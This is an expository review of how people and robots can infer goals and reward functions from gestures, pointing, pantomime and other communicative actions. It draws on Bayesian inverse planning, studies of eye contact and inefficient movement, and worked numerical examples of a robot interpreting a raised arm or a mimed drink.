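# Inferring Goals and Rewards from Gestures and Other Communicative Actions

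## Why gestures mislead a system that infers goals from behaviour

Goal inference means working out what people want from what they do. Psychologists study how humans do it, and engineers try to build machines, especially robots, that can do it too. Most methods treat behaviour as an attempt to get something done, an assumption that suits gestures poorly. Suppose a person sitting at a table points at a mug on the far side, then curls her empty hand, lifts it to her mouth and tips it back. Almost anyone watching would gather that she wants a drink, even though neither gesture has physically brought the mug any closer to her.

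### Acting on the world and acting on an observer

A person performs an instrumental action to change the physical world, such as reaching for a cup or cycling across town. She performs a communicative action to change what someone else believes or does, and it works only if they understand it. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, give the wave, the wink and the nod as everyday examples. A wave acknowledges someone's presence and a nod expresses agreement with an argument, but neither changes the physical surroundings. The sender is whoever makes the signal, and the observer is the human or machine that interprets it.

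Communicative actions differ from ordinary ones in their purpose, which can be hard to tell from the shape of a movement. An arm straining towards a bucket just out of reach looks much like an arm pointing at the bucket. Tomasello (2006) argues in *Why Don't Apes Point?* that understanding them takes two different abilities. An observer can understand the reach just by seeing that the person wants to get into the bucket, but understanding the point requires seeing that the person is doing it for the observer's benefit and intends it to be informative. That intention concerns the observer's mind and is not visible in the arm or the bucket.

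Pointing is the simplest of these signals. Tomasello (2021), in *Communicating Without Conventions*, describes a man in a bar who waits until the bartender looks at him and then points to his empty glass. The man wants the bartender to notice that the glass is empty, which Tomasello calls the referential intention, and to fill it as a result, which he calls the social intention. An observer can get one of these right and the other wrong.

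Pantomime is acting out an action without performing it. People can use it when there is nothing to point at, because it gets the observer to imagine an absent object or movement. For example, Tomasello lacked the words for what he wanted in an Italian cheese shop, so he twiddled his fingers as if sprinkling grated cheese on pasta.

Other gestures, such as the thumbs-up and the OK sign, are "emblems", which CARTA, a research centre for the study of human origins, describes as conventional and specific to a culture. An observer from another culture may therefore have no way to work out their meaning from their form. Approving and disapproving reactions are harder to classify. The psychologists Ekman and Friesen's 1969 scheme of nonverbal behaviour, which Cartmill and Goldin-Meadow (2015) say researchers still use, puts emblems and displays of feeling in separate categories, but a frown could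 belong to either. A person may frown at a robot to tell it to stop, or merely because she is annoyed.

The last case is the communicative demonstration, in which a person does a task in a way that shows an observer something about it. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) give the example of an adult teaching a child to tie her shoes. The adult goes slowly, exaggerates, and pauses at or repeats the steps that matter. These movements both tie the shoe and teach the child, so a system that classified every movement as either instrumental or communicative would miss one of the two purposes.

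### How goal inference works

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a review for engineers, split the problem in two. A forward model predicts what a person will do, given what she believes and wants. An inverse model runs the other way, from what she did to what she probably believes and wants. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

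The vertical bar means "given", and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal), the prior, is how probable the goal was before the person moved; at breakfast, a wish for coffee has a higher prior than a wish for a stapler. P(action | goal), the likelihood, is how probable the action would be if the person had that goal, which comes from the forward model. P(goal | action), the posterior, is how probable the goal is once the observer has seen the action. The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to one.

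*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses this rule to model how people interpret each other's actions. In the simplest version of the model, a goal is a state of the environment, such as standing at a certain spot, and every step carries a small penalty until the person gets there. Someone with a goal will therefore tend to take the shortest path to it, and each step off that path counts against that goal. The prior also determines which goals are considered. A goal left out has a prior of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise its probability.

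A goal of this kind is either met or not, but most wants come in degrees. The person at the table may prefer tea to water, prefer water now to tea in ten minutes, and care a good deal that neither spills on her papers. A reward function can represent all of these preferences by giving each possible course of events a number, which is higher the more she wants it. Such a function is hard to write down, so researchers try to have machines learn it from what people do. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out that people communicate some of this evidence on purpose and leak the rest without meaning to. Their example of a leak is a row of shoes at the front door, which somebody made the effort to line up and so presumably likes that way.

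The same Bayesian step works for reward functions as for goals, provided the observer has a likelihood. The usual choice is the noisy-rational rule:

P(action | reward) ∝ exp(β × value)

"Reward" is the reward function that the observer is considering. "Value" is the average reward, after costs, that the action would bring under that function. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. β (beta) is a number, zero or above, for how reliably the person picks the better option. To turn the results into probabilities, the observer divides each by the sum of the results for all the actions she could have taken. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, she picks better options more reliably, and in the limit she always picks the best one.

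Psychologists, economists and AI researchers all use this rule, often calling it "softmax" or "Boltzmann-rational" choice. Jeon and colleagues justify it by supposing that the observer knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The rule is then the distribution that assumes the least beyond that fact, and a wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

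### A hand in mid-air

This example applies the two formulas to a gesture, using invented numbers. A person sits at a table with a mug and a book on it. Getting the thing she wants gives her a reward of 3, moving her arm subtracts 1, and sitting still subtracts nothing. The last column adds an odd possibility, that she wants her hand to hang in the air in the direction of the mug.

| Value of each action | She wants the mug | She wants the book | She wants her hand in mid-air |
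|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the mug | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Grasp the book | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Point at the mug | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Point at the book | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sit still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β set to 1 and the last column ignored for now, goal inference works as it should when she grasps the mug. An observer who began with even odds between mug and book should now be 95 per cent confident that she wants the mug. If she points at the mug instead, the observer learns nothing. Pointing is worth −1 to her whichever object she wants, so its probability is about 1 in 26 either way, and the odds stay even.

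If we put the last column back with a prior of 2 per cent and split the remaining 98 equally between mug and book, her pointing raises the probability that she wants her hand in mid-air to 29 per cent. The observer becomes more confident in this mistake when it assumes she is more efficient, and with β at 2 the probability rises to 89 per cent.

A system that infers goals from behaviour can reasonably mistake a gesture for movement made for its own sake. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, distinguish external goals, such as getting an object, from movement-based goals, where the movement is itself the point, as when a dancer slides right, slides left and jumps. They argue that any movement would fit some movement-based goal, and that there are so many of these goals that each deserves only a tiny prior. An observer should therefore infer one only when a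 movement is clearly intentional and no external goal explains it. This rule gives the right answer for dance, but pointing a finger also meets both conditions. According to Royka and colleagues, people also conclude that someone simply meant to make the movement when no other purpose seems plausible, but they interpret the movement as communicative when somebody is present to receive the signal. The system's error comes less from its calculations than from its list of candidate goals, which doesn't include communication.

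A system without mid-air goals on its list can instead treat the gesture as noise. Baker and colleagues imagine a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. A model that allows her only one fixed destination can explain this only by giving her a low β, which means treating her as erratic. Giving the person at the table a low β would also make her ordinary actions reveal less. If β is lowered to 0.1 to accommodate the pointing, even grasping the mug moves the observer from even odds to just 57 per cent.

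Richer models can misread the gesture in more ways. Baker and colleagues also consider people who change goals halfway and people who run an errand on the way to somewhere else. In the scene at the table, a model that allows for changes of goal might infer that she wanted the mug, gave up, and then wanted to touch her face. A model that allows for false beliefs might infer that she thinks there is a cup in her hand. Pantomime leads to this kind of error because it has to resemble the real action closely enough for the observer to recognise it, while still making clear that it is not the real action. Tomasello uses the word "quarantine" for the observer's part, which is to keep the pretence apart from ordinary action.

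Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) observe that existing goal-recognition systems typically rely on a model of near-optimal behaviour, which may not match what the person actually does. Their method, GRAIL, instead learns from examples how people behave under each candidate goal, including when they behave suboptimally. This should help with clumsy or roundabout actions, but whether it would help with pointing presumably depends on whether the examples include pointing.

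### Is pointing not efficient after all?

A good objection to all this is that pointing is an efficient way to get a mug if someone nearby will pass it. The noisy-rational rule doesn't require a person to fetch the mug herself. If the observer has a 90 per cent chance of passing whichever object she points at, pointing at the mug is worth 1.7 to her if she wants the mug (0.9 × 3, less 1 for the effort) and still −1 if she wants the book. At β = 1, an observer who starts at even odds and sees her point at the mug is now 94 per cent confident that she wants it, almost as confident as after seeing her grasp it.

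So we can keep the assumption that people act sensibly, but we have to drop the narrow view of what their actions can affect. Royka and colleagues similarly hold that communicating and acting on the world both come from minds pursuing their goals efficiently. The source of the 90 per cent is a problem, though, because pointing works only if the observer understands it, and here the observer is the system that is trying to work out what pointing means.

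Ho and colleagues avoid the circularity by starting with a literal observer, who assumes that the person is only pursuing the task. The sender then chooses her actions based on what that observer would conclude, which they call "belief-directed" planning. This suits demonstrations, since a literal observer already learns something from watching a person tie a shoe. It is less suited to pointing, because the literal observer in the example above learned nothing from the point. The meaning of a point must therefore start from something else. Tomasello suggests that it starts from the human habit of following another person's gaze, and that the meaning of pantomime starts from the habit of seeing purpose in what others do.

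### Why the trouble is worth taking

A system that ignored gestures and inferred goals only from instrumental actions would miss a great deal, because those actions are often ambiguous. A person who grasps a mug may want to drink from it, wash it or get it off her papers. The grasp is the same in all three cases, so the observer must wait for her next movement to infer her goal. If she mimes drinking, the observer can infer it at once. Suppose that someone who wanted a drink would make that gesture nine times in ten, and someone who wanted to wash up would make it one time in a hundred. If drinking and washing were equally likely beforehand, the gesture makes the odds 90 to 1 in favour of drinking.

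A person who is communicating can reveal more about her goals than one who is busy with a task, because she can pick the movement that best rules out the alternatives. Someone doing a task picks her movements for the task, and they reveal what she wants only as a by-product. Ho and Griffiths illustrate this with a teacher who wants to convey the idea of even numbers by example. The sequence 2, 4, 6 works much better than 2, 2, 2, which is correct but nearly useless. A learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help can infer even more. Ho and Griffiths also report that algorithms recover reward functions more accurately from people who are showing a task than from people who are merely doing it.

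Gestures also express wants that a person cannot act on alone. The man in the bar will not climb over the counter and pour his own drink, so his instrumental actions will never show exactly what he wants.

However, interpreting a gesture depends heavily on what the sender and observer already share. Tomasello remarks that if a stranger in the street points at the side of a building, the right response is "Huh?" If both people know that one of them is looking for her new dentist's office, the same gesture is immediately clear. An observer needs much less background to interpret a hand closing round a mug. Gestures are potentially the richer evidence, but only for an observer who can supply the context. A system that guesses the context wrongly may do worse than one that ignores the gesture.

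For the scene at the table, the work comes down to five questions, each of which depends on the answers before it:

1. Is it a signal at all? She might be stretching, or scratching her chin.
2. What does it refer to? The finger could pick out the mug, what is in it, the fact that it is empty, or the table underneath.
3. What does she want? Pointing and miming might ask for a drink, offer one, or warn that somebody has already drunk from that mug.
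4. What does the answer imply about her reward function? A request for a drink now is weak evidence about tomorrow, and it leaves open how much she would mind a spill. To draw any conclusion the system needs some idea of what else she could have signalled and what each signal would have stood for.
5. Should the system act or ask? Passing the wrong mug costs a few seconds, while pouring hot coffee for someone who was trying to warn about the mug costs rather more.

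## Telling a signal from an ordinary movement

The woman at the table who lifts a curled hand to her mouth may be miming a drink or covering a yawn. Forgács (2024), in *Meaning as mentalization*, distinguishes two intentions that an observer has to recognise in a sender. The sender's communicative intention is for the observer to realise that she is telling it something, and her informative intention is for it to take in a particular message. The observer needs to recognise only the communicative intention to tell a mime from a yawn.

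Psychologists have looked for three kinds of evidence that a movement is meant as a signal. The sender may give a cue, such as eye contact, that a message is coming. Her movement may make no sense as an attempt to change anything physical. Or it may look like a familiar action, such as drinking, that she is plainly not carrying out.

### Eye contact and other ostensive cues

An ostensive cue is a sign that somebody is addressing you, such as a direct look or the sound of your name. Csibra and Gergely (2009) argue in *Natural pedagogy* that these cues show that the next action is communicative and whom it is for. Their theory, also called natural pedagogy, is that human communication is adapted for passing on general knowledge and that babies are born ready to receive it. Learning this way depends on noticing that someone is addressing you, so Csibra and Gergely think sensitivity to some of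 these cues is probably innate. Newborns prefer faces that look at them to faces that look away, but not when the faces are upside down.

Knowing that an action is communicative changes what a child learns from it. In one experiment that Csibra and Gergely describe, an adult makes a toy mouse hop across a table into a house. Toddlers who copy her tend to put the mouse in the house and leave out the hopping. If she first tells them that the mouse lives in the house, they copy the hopping more often, presumably because the hopping is then the only new information in her demonstration.

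The main evidence that babies treat eye contact as a cue of this kind comes from gaze following. In *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, Senju and Csibra (2008) showed six-month-olds videos of an adult turning towards one of two objects, and tracked the infants' eyes. The infants followed the adult's gaze only if the adult had first looked straight at them or spoken in the exaggerated intonation that people use with babies.

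A simpler explanation is that eye contact interests babies, and an interested baby watches what happens next. To test this, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, showed 22 six-month-olds videos of a woman sitting between two toys. Before turning to one of the toys, she looked directly at the infant, nodded, shivered with her eyes cast down, or did nothing. The infants followed her gaze after the direct look and also after the shiver, which is not a way of addressing anybody. They did not follow it when she had done nothing, and the result for nodding fell just short of statistical significance. They had also spent less time looking at her head when she did nothing (about 1.2 seconds, against 1.5 for the other actions). Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that any human action that grabs an infant's attention is enough to prompt gaze following,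 and that a central claim of natural pedagogy is false.

Later results have not settled the matter. *Infant gaze following depends on communicative signals* (Hernik and Broesch, 2019) found that infants of five to seven months in Vanuatu followed gaze after infant-directed speech but not after adult-directed speech, as natural pedagogy predicts. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* (Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura, 2020) describes two further experiments. In one, by the same group as the shivering study, six-month-olds followed gaze equally after eye contact, after a shiver and after no cue at all, which fits neither account well. In the other, ten-month-olds followed gaze reliably only after eye contact. Eye contact raised their heart rate without making them look at the face any longer, and a higher heart rate predicted gaze following whether or not there had been a communicative cue. So eye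 contact may work partly by exciting the baby, a third explanation alongside simple attention and recognition of a message.

Ishikawa and colleagues also simulated an infant who finds it rewarding to look at whatever an adult is looking at. Once the simulated infant had learned to follow gaze, it did so about 75 per cent of the time, with or without a cue. Differences in what infants had already learned could therefore explain some of the disagreement between laboratories.

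Studies of what babies remember offer a better test, because a baby can follow a gaze without learning anything from it. *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues* (Michel and Thiele, 2025) reviews two decades of experiments that test whether infants later recognise an object an adult has looked at. A toy car or a patterned box that turned towards the object helped little or not at all, but a box with two schematic eyes drawn on it did help, so movement alone is not enough. The results for eye contact are mixed. In some live studies, infants of seven and nine months learned an object better after eye contact. In another series, nine-month-olds followed a woman's gaze when she had looked at them first, and also when she had added a shake of the head or a beep, but they learned the object better only if she had spoken to them in infant-directed speech. *Do the Eyes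 Have It?* (Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders, 2021) reviews 77 papers and concludes that gaze probably helps learning more than other attention-getters do, but warns that too few studies compare the two directly.

The effect of eye contact is much clearer in adults. In *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent*, Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues (2025) had 160 people watch an on-screen character glance around a set of three objects and decide whether it was asking for one of them or merely looking. Participants handed over an object in 98 per cent of trials when the character made eye contact and looked at the same object twice, 77 per cent with eye contact alone, 61 per cent with the repeated look alone, and 40 per cent with neither. The researchers also told participants that the eye movements came from a human in one block of trials and from an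 AI in the other. They report that this belief mattered when the cues were ambiguous, but the gap between blocks was under two percentage points in every condition and not significant in any.

An observer cannot rely only on ostensive cues such as eye contact. Royka and colleagues point out that adults readily recognise new communicative actions without them. They also describe someone who walks towards you, looking at you and waving. Her eye contact shows that she wants to communicate, but not whether the message is in her walk or her wave.

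### Movements that no physical goal explains

Royka and colleagues propose that people answer this by checking the ordinary explanations. If a person wants to communicate, observers expect her to move in a way that quickly shows she is not trying to change the physical world. The researchers write the probability that she does have a physical goal as

P(W | a) ∝ Σ P(a | g) × P(g | W) × P(W)

where the sum runs over every candidate goal g. Here a is the movement, and W is the hypothesis that she is pursuing some physical goal ("world-directed" in their vocabulary, instrumental in the terms used so far). As in ordinary goal inference, the observer multiplies a likelihood by a prior for each goal. It then adds up the products and multiplies the total by the prior probability that she is pursuing any physical goal at all. A movement that fits even one plausible goal keeps the total high. A movement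 that fits none of them brings it close to zero, which makes communication the better explanation.

Royka and colleagues call a movement "rare" if people seldom make it while pursuing physical goals. An inefficient movement may still be common, because people take wrong turns, run errands on the way and walk around things that others cannot see. Repetition is an easy way to make a movement rare, since going back and forth over the same ground leaves everything where it was.

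Their first three studies used a dot moving across a screen. Participants heard that the dot was an anthropologist on an island, who was either doing jobs there or signalling to a helicopter overhead, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that she was communicating. Study 1 had 23 paths and measured the rarity of each as

rarity = 1 − (shortest distance from start to finish ÷ distance travelled)

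A straight walk scores 0, a walk twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, and any walk that ends where it began scores 1. Rarity and the average rating correlated at 0.80, and at 0.87 in a replication with new participants. In Study 2, the researchers kept the distance constant and varied how often the anthropologist retraced her path. Each repetition raised the rating by about 1.4 points.

Study 3 is the best evidence against the explanation that people have just learned that squiggles are signals, because it changed the surroundings and kept the path the same. The anthropologist crossed open ground in one version, and in the other she had lakes on both sides, so the winding path was simply the way through. With the lakes, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99, and from 4.92 to 3.06 in the replication. It fell furthest for the rarest paths. *Movement as a message*, a conference paper on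 the same hypothesis, similarly reports that people respond to the inefficiency of a movement and not to its visual complexity.

Participants might also have chosen "communicating" only because they could think of nothing else. To test this, Royka and colleagues showed the Study 1 videos to other people without mentioning communication, and asked them to suggest what the anthropologist was doing and to rate how hard that was. If rare paths had baffled people, they should have rated rarer paths as harder to explain. The first run found almost no relationship between rarity and difficulty (a correlation of 0.10). In the replication the correlation was 0.38, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, although a regression on the same ratings found no significant effect. Rare paths may be a little harder to explain, but that link is much weaker than the one between rarity and judgments of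 communication.

The formula did about as well as the simple distance measure, with a correlation of 0.77 between its output and people's ratings. People rated repetitive paths as more communicative than the model predicted, and paths that wandered inefficiently towards one corner of the screen as less communicative. Royka and colleagues suggest that both errors reflect how quickly a path rules out a destination, since retracing your steps does so early, whereas a path that drifts one way could be going somewhere until quite late. The correlation rose to 0.90 without these two groups of paths, but dropping a model's worst cases usually improves its fit, so the direction of the errors is better evidence for the role of speed than the higher correlation is.

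The remaining four studies used videos of a woman who breaks off from stirring a bowl to make a hand movement. The researchers filmed six everyday movements, such as wiping her hands or moving her hair, in four versions each: ordinary, displaced to a position where the movement could achieve nothing, repeated three times, and both displaced and repeated. The frame cut off her eyes, so viewers could not use eye contact. In Study 4, displacement raised ratings by about 1.6 points and repetition by 0.8, and both effects held with an actor who did not know what the study was about. Ratings of how weird the movements looked followed a different pattern, so strangeness did not explain the effects. Viewers also found all four versions about equally unfamiliar, so resemblance to known gestures did not explain them either.

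Studies 5 to 7 included the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. In Study 5, people watched a woman make an everyday movement and a displaced or repeated version of it, and said in which one she was communicating. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

| Group | Chose the displaced version | Chose the repeated version |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane', smooth movements | 56% | 63% |
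| Tsimane', natural rhythm | 58% | 61% |
| San Borja, a nearby market town | 61% | 76% |
| US students | 84% | 91% |

All the groups favored the same answer, but the Tsimane' did so only slightly. Royka and colleagues suggest that the Tsimane' may be less used to psychology experiments or may have understood the question differently. The researchers call the result a first step.

In Study 6, participants judged whether the woman was alone in the room, a question that avoided the word "communicating". When she made a displaced and repeated movement, Tsimane' participants inferred a second person 79 per cent of the time and US participants 95 per cent. When she made an everyday movement, most people in both groups thought she was alone. In Study 7, participants explained what she was doing. Among the explanations that gave either a physical or a communicative purpose for displaced and repeated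 movements, 62 per cent of Tsimane' ones and 81 per cent of US ones were communicative. For everyday movements, 84 per cent of Tsimane' explanations and 93 per cent of US ones were physical. These two studies are stronger cross-cultural evidence than the near-even choices in Study 5.

Whether babies reason this way is unknown. In *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, Bas and Mascaro (2023) showed 15-month-olds a character that copied the routes two others took through a maze. One of the two took a winding route because walls blocked any shorter one, and the other took an equally winding route for no visible reason. The infants expected the copier to prefer the character whose detour was needless, so they evidently took the walls into account. Bas and Mascaro say they know of no evidence that infants also interpret needless inefficiency as communication.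 The closest result they cite is that ten-month-olds remembered an object an adult held out along an exaggerated path, but only when the gesture was directed at them.

### A raised arm and a washing line

Suppose that a robot in a garden sees a woman cross the lawn with one arm held above her head. She may be trying to attract somebody's attention. The following numbers are invented. The robot's prior probability that she is signalling is 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for an instrumental action. Someone who was signalling would move like this with probability 0.2, because there are many other ways to signal. Someone who was only crossing a lawn would do so with probability 0.01. Then

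P(signal | movement) = (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.04 ÷ 0.048 ≈ 0.83

Now the robot notices a thin washing line at head height across her path. Holding up an arm is a sensible way to get under it, so the likelihood of the movement as an instrumental action rises to 0.3:

P(signal | movement) = 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.04 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.14

The arm moves exactly the same way in both cases. The lakes had the same effect on the anthropologist's path in Study 3.

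The same calculation can include an ostensive cue such as eye contact. If the woman also looks at the robot, and people look at the robot four times as often when they are signalling to it as when they are not, the odds of a signal quadruple (assuming that the look and the arm movement are independent pieces of evidence). Without the washing line, the probability of a signal rises to 0.95. With the line, it rises only to 0.40, so the physical explanation is still more likely, but the robot is much less sure of it.

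Multiplying the odds by four has the same effect as starting from a prior of 0.5 instead of 0.2. Royka and colleagues gave participants a prior of roughly 0.5 in most of their studies, by telling them that the person would be communicating, or would have company, in about half the videos. Those experiments show which movements people pick out when they already expect signals, not how often they would suspect one unprompted. The explanations in Study 7 come closer to everyday conditions, although participants had just seen an example of someone pointing. For a robot that watches people all day, even 0.2 may be far too high. With a prior of 0.02, the raised arm and no washing line would give only a 0.29 probability that the movement was a signal.

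### Familiar actions that achieve nothing

Mimed actions are a harder case for the physical-goal test because they resemble real ones. *Communicating through Acting* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend who takes a phone call in her car while music is playing and twists an imaginary knob at you. You understand that she wants the volume down because you recognise the motion of turning a knob.

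Gong and colleagues contrast two theories of how people spot such gestures, which they call the parallel theory and the envelope theory. In the parallel theory, the instrumental and communicative readings compete, so the weaker the physical explanation, the more communicative the movement should seem. They count Royka and colleagues' work as support for this theory. In the envelope theory, the communicative reading contains the instrumental one. The observer has to recognise the turning of a knob to see that the friend is communicating about it, so a movement with no recognisable purpose should seem less communicative.

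To separate the theories, the researchers filmed an actress performing 30 actions, such as twisting a puzzle cube. Her movements stayed the same, but the object was either in her hand, on the table within reach but untouched, or missing. The analysis covered 30 students, who each saw every action once, in one of the three settings. They rated how communicative each clip was from 1 to 7 and described what the person was doing. The researchers trained a language model to judge whether each description named a physical purpose, and whether that purpose was the intended one.

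| Where the object was | Average rating | Named some physical purpose | Named the intended purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| In her hand | 4.23 | 98% | 98% |
| On the table, untouched | 5.29 | 89% | 85% |
| Missing | 3.87 | 58% | 42% |

Ratings were lowest when the object was missing, but they should have been highest then if the readings simply competed. When the object was on the table or missing, actions that viewers could name more often got higher ratings. The movements themselves explain little of this, because an action's rating with the object in hand did not predict its rating in either of the other settings.

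A weakness of the study is that participants decided for themselves what "communicative" meant. The scale ran from "definitely not communicating" to "definitely communicating", which suggests a judgement about the actress's intention. But some viewers may have rated how clearly the clip got something across, in which case a mime that nobody could identify would get a low rating.

### How far the findings conflict

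The two sets of results agree more than the theories do. Royka and colleagues created displaced movements by taking an everyday action, such as wiping the hands, and moving it to where it would have no effect. Gong and colleagues did much the same by moving the object from the actress's hand to the table. Ratings rose in both experiments, by about 1.6 and 1.1 points respectively. The conflict is over what happens when the scene also gives no clue to the movement's purpose.

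Participants' expectations affect whether they see a movement as a signal. Royka and colleagues told theirs that the woman came from a remote island and might use gestures they had never seen. A viewer who believes this has no reason to expect a signal to look like what it means, so they can accept an unrecognisable movement as a signal. Gong and colleagues gave no such explanation, so their viewers had to rely on the movement's resemblance to its meaning, which they often could not see without the object.

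The calculation for the raised arm can represent this difference because it has separate likelihoods for a signal and an instrumental action, and the experiments changed different ones. Lakes around a path, or a cube in the hand, make the movement more probable as an instrumental action. Taking the cube off the table leaves that likelihood low but makes the movement harder to understand as a signal, because the viewer can no longer think of a message that would require it. Suppose a drinking movement with a mug on the table has the same likelihoods as the raised arm, 0.2 for a signal and 0.01 for an instrumental action. If removing the mug lowers the first likelihood to 0.03, the probability of a signal falls from 0.83 to 0.43. It would fall much less for viewers who expect strange gestures.

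This account predicts the lowest probability of all for a mug in the hand (0.14, if drinking has a likelihood of 0.3 as an instrumental action), but Gong and colleagues found slightly higher ratings with the object in hand than with no object. This may be because an action can be both instrumental and communicative, like tying a shoe to teach a child. Royka and colleagues acknowledge that their studies treated the two kinds of goal as mutually exclusive. A viewer sitting face to face with an actress who twists a cube might well suspect that she is giving a demonstration. An experiment could test the broader explanation by showing the no-object videos to people who had first heard the island story.

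For now, an observer has good reason to consider both likelihoods. If it checks only whether a physical goal explains the movement, it will mistake every meaningless twitch for a signal. It will miss a thumbs-up, which doesn't resemble any physical task, if it checks only whether it recognises the action.

### Clumsiness, habits and hidden obstacles

The most common mistake is likely to be taking an ordinary movement for a signal. The sum in the formula covers only the goals the observer has thought of, and Royka and colleagues used very simple ones, such as walking to a particular place. They say that a fuller model would have to allow for incompetence and for people looking for information. A robot that doesn't account for these possibilities could interpret a man groping for a light switch as waving at it. Someone shaking a cramped hand would be even easier to misread, because the movement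 is repeated, touches nothing and happens in mid-air.

Habits cause the same trouble, and they vary from person to person. If the woman in the garden has a stiff shoulder and stretches it overhead on one walk in ten, the likelihood of the movement as an ordinary action is 0.1, and the probability that it is a signal falls from 0.83 to 0.33. A robot could learn this from examples, as Elhadad and colleagues' GRAIL does, if it had seen her stretch before and had not recorded each stretch as a greeting.

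An observer can also miss a real signal when the movement has a plausible physical purpose. Ethnographers have noted that people disguise rude gestures this way, for instance by scratching an eye with the middle finger. They can deny the insult because observers normally treat scratching as an ordinary movement. In signing, repetition may be part of the grammar. American Sign Language forms some nouns by repeating verb signs, and German Sign Language forms some plurals by repeating nouns. Royka and colleagues suggest that people in a signed conversation already expect movements to be communicative, so they have less need for features that mark a movement as a signal. A system tuned to isolated gestures could easily misinterpret signing.

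To find out whether a system is reasoning about goals or reacting to shapes, a tester can change the context while keeping the movement the same. For example, the tester could show it the same recording of the raised arm with the washing line visible and with the line edited out. A system that gives the same answer both times is responding to the arm. The tester could also add or remove a person who could receive the signal, since people take that into account too. With mimes, the tester can move the object from the hand to the table and then take it away, as Gong and colleagues did.

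Such a test shows whether the system uses the context it has, but it cannot supply missing context. If the robot's camera is too coarse to pick up the washing line, 0.83 is the right answer given the information it has, even though the woman is not signalling. If the robot sees the line later, it can correct itself only if it has not already ruled out the instrumental explanation in favour of a greeting.

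## How people shape movements so that others see a signal

The calculation for the woman with her arm in the air used an invented value, 0.2, for the probability that she would make that movement if she were signaling. To work out a real value, a robot would need a model of how people choose their signals. A woman who wants the robot's attention could raise an arm, wave or walk in circles, but she will probably avoid anything that looks like gardening. She chooses a movement based on how she expects the robot to interpret it, and the robot interprets it using its own expectations about what she would choose.

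### A sender who thinks about the observer

Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues (2021), in *I Know You Know I'm Signaling*, break this circle by starting with a simple sender who gives no thought to the observer. They then add an observer who reasons about the simple sender, and finally a thoughtful sender who reasons about that observer. The last two steps use one rule each:

Observer: P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal)

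Sender: P(movement | signalling) ∝ P(signalling | movement) × P(movement)

The observer's rule is Bayes' rule again, applied to only two kinds of goal, signalling and getting something physical done. Under the sender's rule, she favours movements that the observer would confidently take for signals. P(movement) is how likely she was to make the movement anyway, and we assume it is equal for all movements in the example below.

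A person on a grid takes exactly two steps. She can go straight up, straight down, up and back, or down and back. Everything she might want to reach is at the top. If the simple sender wants something there, she always goes straight up, and if she is signalling, she picks one of the four movements at random. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of goal, so

P(signalling | straight up) = (1/4 × 1/2) ÷ (1/4 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 0.2

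The other three movements serve no physical goal, so the observer is certain that they are signals. The thoughtful sender therefore gives going straight up a weight of 0.2 and each of the other movements a weight of 1, for a total of 3.2. She goes straight up 1/16 of the time (0.2 ÷ 3.2) and makes each of the other movements 5/16 of the time (1 ÷ 3.2).

If there are equally attractive things to reach at the bottom too, someone with a physical goal goes up half the time and down half the time. The observer then assigns a probability of 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3 to either straight walk being a signal. The weights become 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

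| Movement | Chance observer sees a signal (one goal area) | How often sender uses it | Chance observer sees a signal (two goal areas) | How often sender uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight up | 0.2 | 1/16 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| Straight down | 1 | 5/16 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| Up and back | 1 | 5/16 | 1 | 3/8 |
| Down and back | 1 | 5/16 | 1 | 3/8 |

Royka and colleagues present their results in charts and don't print these fractions, but the fractions follow from their formulas and agree with the pattern they describe. The sender avoids heading efficiently towards the goal area when there is only one, and prefers to double back when there are two.

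A sender is easier to understand when she thinks about the observer. The observer would recognise the thoughtful sender's signals with an average probability of 0.95 in the first layout and 0.83 in the second, compared with 0.80 and 0.67 for the simple sender's. The model doesn't include an observer who expects a thoughtful sender, but such an observer could apply Bayes' rule once more. With one goal area, this observer would give a walk straight up only a 1 in 17 chance of being a signal, because a thoughtful sender would rarely choose it.

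### Signalling to a partner on a spaceship

Royka and colleagues tested both layouts with an online game. In the first experiment, 78 people steered a robot's arm over buttons to fly a spaceship. An alarm warned them of aliens twelve times in five minutes. Participants believed that a partner had to fight the aliens but could not see or hear the alarm, so they had to signal with the arm. They also believed that the partner could see the arm but not the buttons, and knew only that the buttons were in the top half of the screen. Each button earned a point, and participants expected the game to multiply their points by the number of alarms the partner answered. The partner did not exist, so nobody could find out by trial and error which signals worked.

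As the model predicts, people mostly signalled where there was nothing to press. They spent about 2.2 seconds longer in the empty bottom half of the screen during ten-second intervals with an alarm than during those without one. A coder found that 69.3 per cent of signals stayed entirely in the bottom half, while 8.9 per cent moved through both halves. In the second experiment, with 77 people, buttons covered the whole screen, and participants repeated their movements instead. Coders who watched replays without the buttons or alarms counted about 9.6 more repetitions in the intervals with an alarm.

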